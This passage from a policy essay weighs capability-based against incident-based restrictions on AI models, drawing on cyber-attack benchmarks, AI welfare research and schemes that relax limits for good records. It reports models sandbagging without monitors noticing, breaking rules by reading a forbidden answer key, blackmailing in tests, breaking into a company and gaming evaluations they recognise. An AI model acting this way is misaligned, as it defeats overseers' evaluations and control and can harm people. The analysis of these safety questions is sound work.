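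Astra's results depended heavily on the choice of test. It scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which asks models to turn known flaws into attacks, and 42.4 percent on ExploitGym. OpenAI did not fully trust the perfect score, because the model might have seen the answers in training, so it wrote a new test from 20 recent flaws. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the outside security firm Irregular, found that Astra's success rate on attacks against real software and hardware was 63 percent on Easy challenges, 30 percent on Medium ones and 39 percent on Hard ones, compared with 14, 15 and 17 percent for Sol. Both models did better on the Hard challenges than on the Medium ones, so the firm's ratings evidently did not match how difficult the challenges were for the models. Neither model solved a challenge in the top tier, Elite, and someone who had seen only those results might have concluded that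 Astra was far from Critical.

A model might also do badly on a test on purpose. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that when testers told Astra to underperform strategically, it could do so without the company's monitors noticing. Nobody has shown that it does this unprompted. But a threshold based on test scores works only if the model tries its best, so restricting models by capability, regardless of their conduct, still depends on good conduct during the test.

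Presuming the capability avoids this problem, because nothing a model does can change how much computing power was used to train it. But it leads to more mistakes. Training methods improve, so a model trained with less than 10²⁵ operations may come to outperform older models above that threshold, and a wasteful training run can produce a mediocre model that the presumption still covers. It is probably best to use a crude presumption to decide which models need a close look, then let test results override it in either direction. OpenAI did something similar in August, when it acted because it couldn't rule out a Critical rating, then continued testing. Waiting for proof would have been much worse, because the proof turned out to be a working attack on a browser.

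### No reason to behave well

Prisons offer early release partly because a prisoner who can gain nothing by good behaviour has little reason to behave. A model whose limits depend only on its ability likewise seems to have little reason to behave well.

This worry assumes that models behave well in order to get something. A developer mostly shapes a model's conduct in training, and an instance whose task ends tonight has little to gain from looser limits next month, just as it had little to fear from the threats in the previous section. Rewarding a good record might even do harm, since any model that cared about its freedom would have a reason to behave well while testers were watching. A capability threshold gives the same model a reason to appear less capable, which is also bad, but presumptions can deal with that.

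The objection is stronger for developers. If every model above the line faced the same limits, a company that spent heavily on making its model trustworthy would gain nothing from it, and its rivals would have little reason to do the same. In practice the limits are more flexible. Astra's conduct did not affect its rating, but OpenAI could release a Critical model only after deciding that its safeguards were good enough, and it counted Astra's training to respect restrictions among those safeguards. A better-behaved model therefore reaches customers sooner. Regulators who write their own thresholds would do well to copy this and state what a developer can do to earn lighter duties.

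### If AI systems have interests

According to the previous section, uncertainty about models' moral standing is a small problem for preventive restrictions, because the danger to people justifies restraint whether or not models have moral standing. Class-wide limits make the problem somewhat larger because they may cover every advanced model, including many that would never have hurt anybody, and could last as long as the models have the capability.

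In *Is There a Tension Between AI Safety and AI Welfare?* (2025), the philosophers Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and Toni Sims point out that developers constrain, deceive, monitor and alter their models for the sake of safety, and that doing the same to humans or animals would raise serious ethical questions. They conclude that there is a moderately strong tension between protecting people from AI systems and treating the systems well, in case they matter morally. Calling a restriction preventive would not ease this tension, because if a model has interests, being confined as a precaution is as bad for it as being confined as a punishment.

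Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Welfare for AI Safety*, reply that safety researchers have their own reasons to care. They define functional welfare as dispositions that resemble signs of doing well or badly and that vary with how well the model takes itself to be doing at its goals. They leave open whether the model feels anything. In their experiment, rejecting the answers of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, made it more frustrated by several measures and more likely to break rules. Its rate of looking at a forbidden answer key rose by 38 percentage points. Further training lowered the frustration. Other researchers they cite pushed a model's internal state towards desperation, and its rate of blackmail in a test rose from 22 to 72 percent.

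If this generalises, some restrictions could make a model more dangerous, because a model whose actions are constantly blocked may end up in a similar state. But Jhaveri and colleagues admit that the effects are weaker when nobody manipulates the model's internals, Gemma 3 27B is a modest model by current standards, and having an answer rejected is not the same as lacking internet access. Their results are better evidence about how to design restrictions than about whether to impose them.

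Developers can easily design restrictions that burden models less. Withholding a model from the public means that fewer instances run, which is hard to call a hardship for any of them. When a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, Anthropic passes the request to a weaker model, so no instance of Fable 5 is refused anything. Monitors that repeatedly interrupt a running model are harder to defend, but a developer that uses them could at least tell the model why the task was stopped and offer it a permitted way to finish or give up.

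### Comparison with incident-based limits

| | Class-wide limit | Incident-based limit |
|---|---|---|
| Error | Restrains capable models that would have done no harm, and misses weaker ones that misbehave | Misses dangerous models that nobody has caught, and can overreact to a fluke or a faulty test |
| Timing | Can apply before any harm | Applies after at least one incident |
| Fairness | Equal ability brings equal treatment, even where the risk differs | Equal conduct brings equal treatment, but only among models that someone has tested |

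The best argument for class-wide limits is that they can take effect before an incident. Under a rule that applied only after one, criminals would have been able to try out Mythos Preview first. When a single failure could be catastrophic, acting early matters more than being fair to a model that has done nothing wrong.

In 2026, capability thresholds also missed some models that were involved in security incidents. Sol took part in the attack on Hugging Face but was not rated Critical. Claude Opus 4.7 broke into a real company during a test, though Anthropic had never considered it dangerous enough to withhold. A developer that relied only on its top threshold would have had no grounds to restrict either model. Incident-based limits covered these cases, but only because the companies reviewed their logs. A company with poor logs would have found less and restricted less.

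Neither approach satisfies Mayson's parity principle, which requires equal treatment of equal risks, because ability and past record are each only one part of risk. Class-wide limits do have an advantage in fairness if they apply to every developer. Anthropic complained in June that the government had recalled its product for a weakness found throughout the industry, and in its later post it asked for rules that apply equally to all frontier developers. Anthropic was not neutral, since it had just lost its best product for 18 days, but the request is reasonable.

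### Relaxing the limits for a good record

The two approaches make different mistakes, so it makes sense to combine them, and one kind of combination already exists. OpenAI gives vetted defenders versions of its models that refuse less, such as GPT-5.6-Cyber, which it introduced in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). It also makes Astra refuse more requests from accounts it considers high-risk. These adjustments depend on who the user is, not on how the model has behaved, which suits a limit meant to prevent misuse. A user who loses access can reasonably ask whether the company is judging his guilt or his risk, and the five tests would apply to him.

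Another possible scheme would set strict limits for a whole class and relax them for any model that builds up a good record. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* (November 2026) comes close to this. OpenAI trained the model to stay within the scope that researchers set and is widening access to trusted defenders, so the limits depend on confidence in both the model and the user.

How many clean tests a developer should require depends on the test and on the developer's limit on expected harm. Cedar has an expected harm of 0.245 and a 5 percent chance of being reckless. If testing catches 60 percent of reckless models and wrongly flags 2 percent of others, one clean result lowers Cedar's expected harm to about 0.16 and a second lowers it to about 0.13. A developer with a limit of 0.20 could release it after one clean test, and a developer with a limit of 0.15 could release it after two. If most reckless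 models recognise the test, so that it catches only 10 percent of them, getting below 0.20 would take 5 clean tests and getting below 0.15 would take 13. Even these numbers are optimistic, because they treat each test as an independent chance to catch the model. A model that recognises one test will probably recognise the next, in which case later clean results add almost no evidence.

Even if the developer somehow became certain that Cedar was not reckless, Cedar would still have a 1 percent chance of causing harm by mistake. Because that harm would be ten times as bad as Alder's, Cedar's expected harm would be 0.10, which is above the limit of 0.05. No record could lift the restriction, and a developer in that position should say so instead of promising to reward good behaviour.

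Relaxing a limit for good conduct makes conduct matter again, but it need not bring back blame. Car insurers charge less to drivers who have gone five years without a claim. A driver who loses the discount after a crash pays more because the insurer now thinks he is more likely to make another claim, and the insurer need not blame him for the crash. One way to check a developer's scheme is to ask whether it would relax the limits for a model with no track record if researchers could show by other means, such as examining its internal workings, that it was equally safe. If it would not, and the evidence really is as good, the developer is treating freedom as something a model has to deserve.

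Blame is more likely to play a part when a developer withdraws a relaxation it has already granted. If a model with a good record falsifies a test result, returning it to the class default treats it like an untested model. That is lenient if anything, because the developer now has evidence against it, and stricter limits could be justified if it is now riskier than others in its class. But suppose the developer then finds the cause, retrains the model and gets a long run of clean results from tests the model does not recognise. A new model with those results would have its limits relaxed. If the developer still refuses because this model has already had its chance, it is punishing the model rather than responding to its estimated risk.
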